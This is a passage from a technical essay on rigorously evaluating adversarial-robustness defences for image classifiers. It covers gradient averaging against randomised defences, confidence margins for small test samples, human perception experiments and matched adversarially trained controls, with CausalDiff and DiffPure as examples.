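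A defence that shows none of the five signs can still fail to be robust, though it is now common to argue otherwise. Popovic and colleagues demonstrated this with a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations, and which earlier work had reported showed none of the signs. They trained it adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with ordinary PGD, then with PGD that averages the gradient over 25 random draws at each step. The table shows results for a perturbation budget of 4/255.

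| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 78.12% | 50.94% | – |
| Noise in the weights, one strength per layer | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |
| Noise in the weights, one strength per weight | 79.76% | 63.40% | 48.00% |
| Noise in the activations, one strength per layer | 82.08% | 55.12% | 42.64% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add 4 to 12 points. When the attack uses averaged gradients, all the noisy networks do worse than the network without noise. This may be because the noise also weakened the attack used in training, so the noisy networks were trained on easier examples.

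Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checklist, though they acknowledge that even this won't reveal every case of masking. CiiV is one of the defences that need this test.

### Averaging over randomness

The technique is called expectation over transformation. At each step, the attacker runs the model T times with fresh randomness and uses the average gradient:

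(1/T) · Σₜ ∇ₓ L( f(x, rₜ), y )

where rₜ is the random draw in run t. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel value is 1, but the model's randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single run gives the right sign only 58% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Averaging 25 runs reduces the noise to 1 and gives the right sign 84% of the time, and 100 runs give it 98% of the time. The price is computation, since an attack of 100 steps with 25 runs each needs 2,500 gradients per picture.

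For models with random components, AutoAttack averages 20 gradients at each step. Croce and Hein used this version on ME-Net, a defence that discards random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. ME-Net's reported accuracy at 8/255 was 40.8%, and AutoAttack lowered it to 18.2%. Tramèr and colleagues lowered it to 15% with their own attack.

The right number of runs, T, depends on the model. The tester can compute the averaged gradient twice and compare the two directions, then raise T until they agree and accuracy stops falling. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* includes a check of this kind. The gradients of its full classifier differed little between runs, while DiffPure's were more than 640 times as random by the same measure. On 64 pictures, the full classifier's robust accuracy was 68.75% whether the attack averaged one, five or ten runs.

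The purification step on its own is more concerning. When an ordinary network classified the purified pictures, accuracy under attack was 71.68% if each purification step used one random noise level, but only 2.34% if each step averaged over all noise levels, which removes much of the randomness. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* attributes this difference to randomness smoothing the model's output, which leaves fewer adversarial examples. Another possible explanation is that the attack failed to cope with the randomness. CausalDiff purifies pictures in nearly the same way, with a random noise level at each step, so an independent test of it should report accuracy for different numbers of runs.

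The tester also has to say how often the model classifies each attacked picture, which made a large difference for DiffPure.

### How many pictures the result rests on

Strong attacks are slow, so researchers often run them on a small sample of the test set. A result of p on n randomly chosen pictures has a 95% margin of about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report that CausalDiff has 56.25% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, an improvement of 3.13 points over the robust diffusion classifier's 53.12%. The 53.12% comes from *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, which tested only 128 random images because of limited time, according to its appendix. In CausalDiff's appendix, Zhang and colleagues give a sample size of 512 for the traffic signs but none for CIFAR-100, though they say in the paper that they follow the same setting as the earlier work.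 CausalDiff's two CIFAR-100 figures, 56.25% and 65.62%, also exactly match 72 and 84 correct answers out of 128.

This suggests a sample of 128 images but doesn't prove it, because every multiple of 1/128 is also a multiple of 1/512. If the sample had been 512 images, there would have been about a 1 in 16 chance that both figures were multiples of 1/128.

With 128 images, the difference is four correct answers, 72 against 68. The margin of error on each accuracy is about 8.6 percentage points. If the two accuracies come from separate samples, the margin on the difference is about 12 points, four times the difference.

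Testing both models on the same images would make the comparison more precise, because only the images on which they disagree matter. Even so, a lead of four images would not be enough to show which model is better. In the most favourable case, CausalDiff would be right and its rival wrong on four images, and they would agree on the rest. Two equally good models that disagreed on four images would produce such a one-sided split one time in eight. If the models instead disagreed on 24 images and split them 14 to 10, two equally good models would show a gap at least that large more than half the time. With separate samples, each model would need to be tested on about 2,000 images before the margin of error shrank to the size of the reported gain.

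If both models were tested on 512 images, as the figures suggest, chance in the choice of images can't explain CausalDiff's lead on CIFAR-10. Its 83.01% has a margin of error of 3.3 points, the 70.90% of the best ℓ∞ adversarial training has a margin of 3.9, and the 12-point difference between them has a margin of about 5. A weak attack could still explain the lead, because these margins don't account for adversarial examples within the budget that the attack missed. They also don't account for differences between training runs.

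### Comparing the model with people

This defence is meant to produce a classifier that makes mistakes only where people would too. Testing this requires attacking the model and then showing the attacked pictures to people.

Human and machine errors overlap somewhat. Linsley and colleagues mention evidence that attacks on image networks can also affect people who see the images very briefly, which Elsayed and others (2018) studied. They also mention the suggestion that people can decipher adversarial images that look like nonsense. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested this by asking people to guess the machine's label. Veerabadran and others (2023) looked for a subtler effect, a bias in people's choices between pictures. Other researchers object that an experiment's design can make people and networks look more or less alike.

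None of these effects shows that people are fooled in the way networks are. People can guess that a machine would call a pattern "armadillo" without seeing an armadillo themselves. A bias in a forced choice can also be real but small. If people pick the attacker's class 54% of the time when chance would give 50%, the perturbation has influenced them, but nearly all of them would still correctly call the picture a cow if they could give any answer.

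A test of the defence should therefore be stricter, letting people see each picture for as long as they like and choose from all the classes. They should see some pictures unaltered, some with the perturbation that fooled the model, and some with that perturbation turned upside down. Turning it upside down keeps the amount of distortion the same but changes its arrangement, which shows whether people err because of what the perturbation depicts or only because the picture is damaged.

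Suppose a model misclassifies 300 of 1,000 attacked pictures, and people still give the original label for 285 of them. People share the other 15 errors, so the model's accuracy by a human standard is 71.5% instead of 70%. The correction will probably be small for any model at 8/255, since perturbations of that size are hard to notice.

Larger perturbations are more informative. For each picture, the tester can find the smallest perturbation that fools the defended model, then compute one of equal size against an adversarially trained model. If people make many more mistakes on the first set, fooling the defended model required changing what people look at. This experiment could measure what Schott and colleagues judged only by eye for their digit classifier. It needs many different pictures as well as many people, because a hundred answers about one ambiguous 4 are weak evidence about other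 digits.

### A matched control

A defence can pass all these tests even if its robustness comes from something other than the interpretable features. The most useful comparison is with an adversarially trained model of the same size, trained with the same data and compute and tested against an equally strong attack.

Equal data means the same training pictures, including generated ones. Equal size means counting every network the defence uses, such as a diffusion model or a separate part detector. Compute includes the work done for each test picture, which published comparisons often leave out. CausalDiff needs far more time per picture than the large network it is compared with. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* lists three methods that add test-time computation to adversarially trained networks of that size. Their reported robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 are between 71.00%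 and 72.66%, compared with 70.90% for a network without it. Extra computation of those kinds therefore added little, which makes it a less likely explanation for CausalDiff's 83.01%.

The control model should also be trained against the same kind of attack used in the test. Linsley and colleagues compared harmonized networks with networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks but tested both with ℓ2 attacks, which probably made adversarial training look less effective than it is.

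If the defence includes adversarial training, the experiment needs four models: an ordinary model, one with only the causal part, one with only adversarial training, and one with both. Tramèr and colleagues found that several defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The attack used in training was too weak against the combined model, so the training attack also has to go through every stage of the defence. The developer should train each model several times, because gains of one or two points are common in this field and two runs of the same method can differ by that much.

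For methods that use human marks, the developer can easily add another control by giving each training picture the marks from a different picture and training again. The shuffled marks impose the same kind of penalty but no longer show where the hooves are. If robustness rises as much as it did with the real marks, the gain comes from the penalty, not from the features that people chose.
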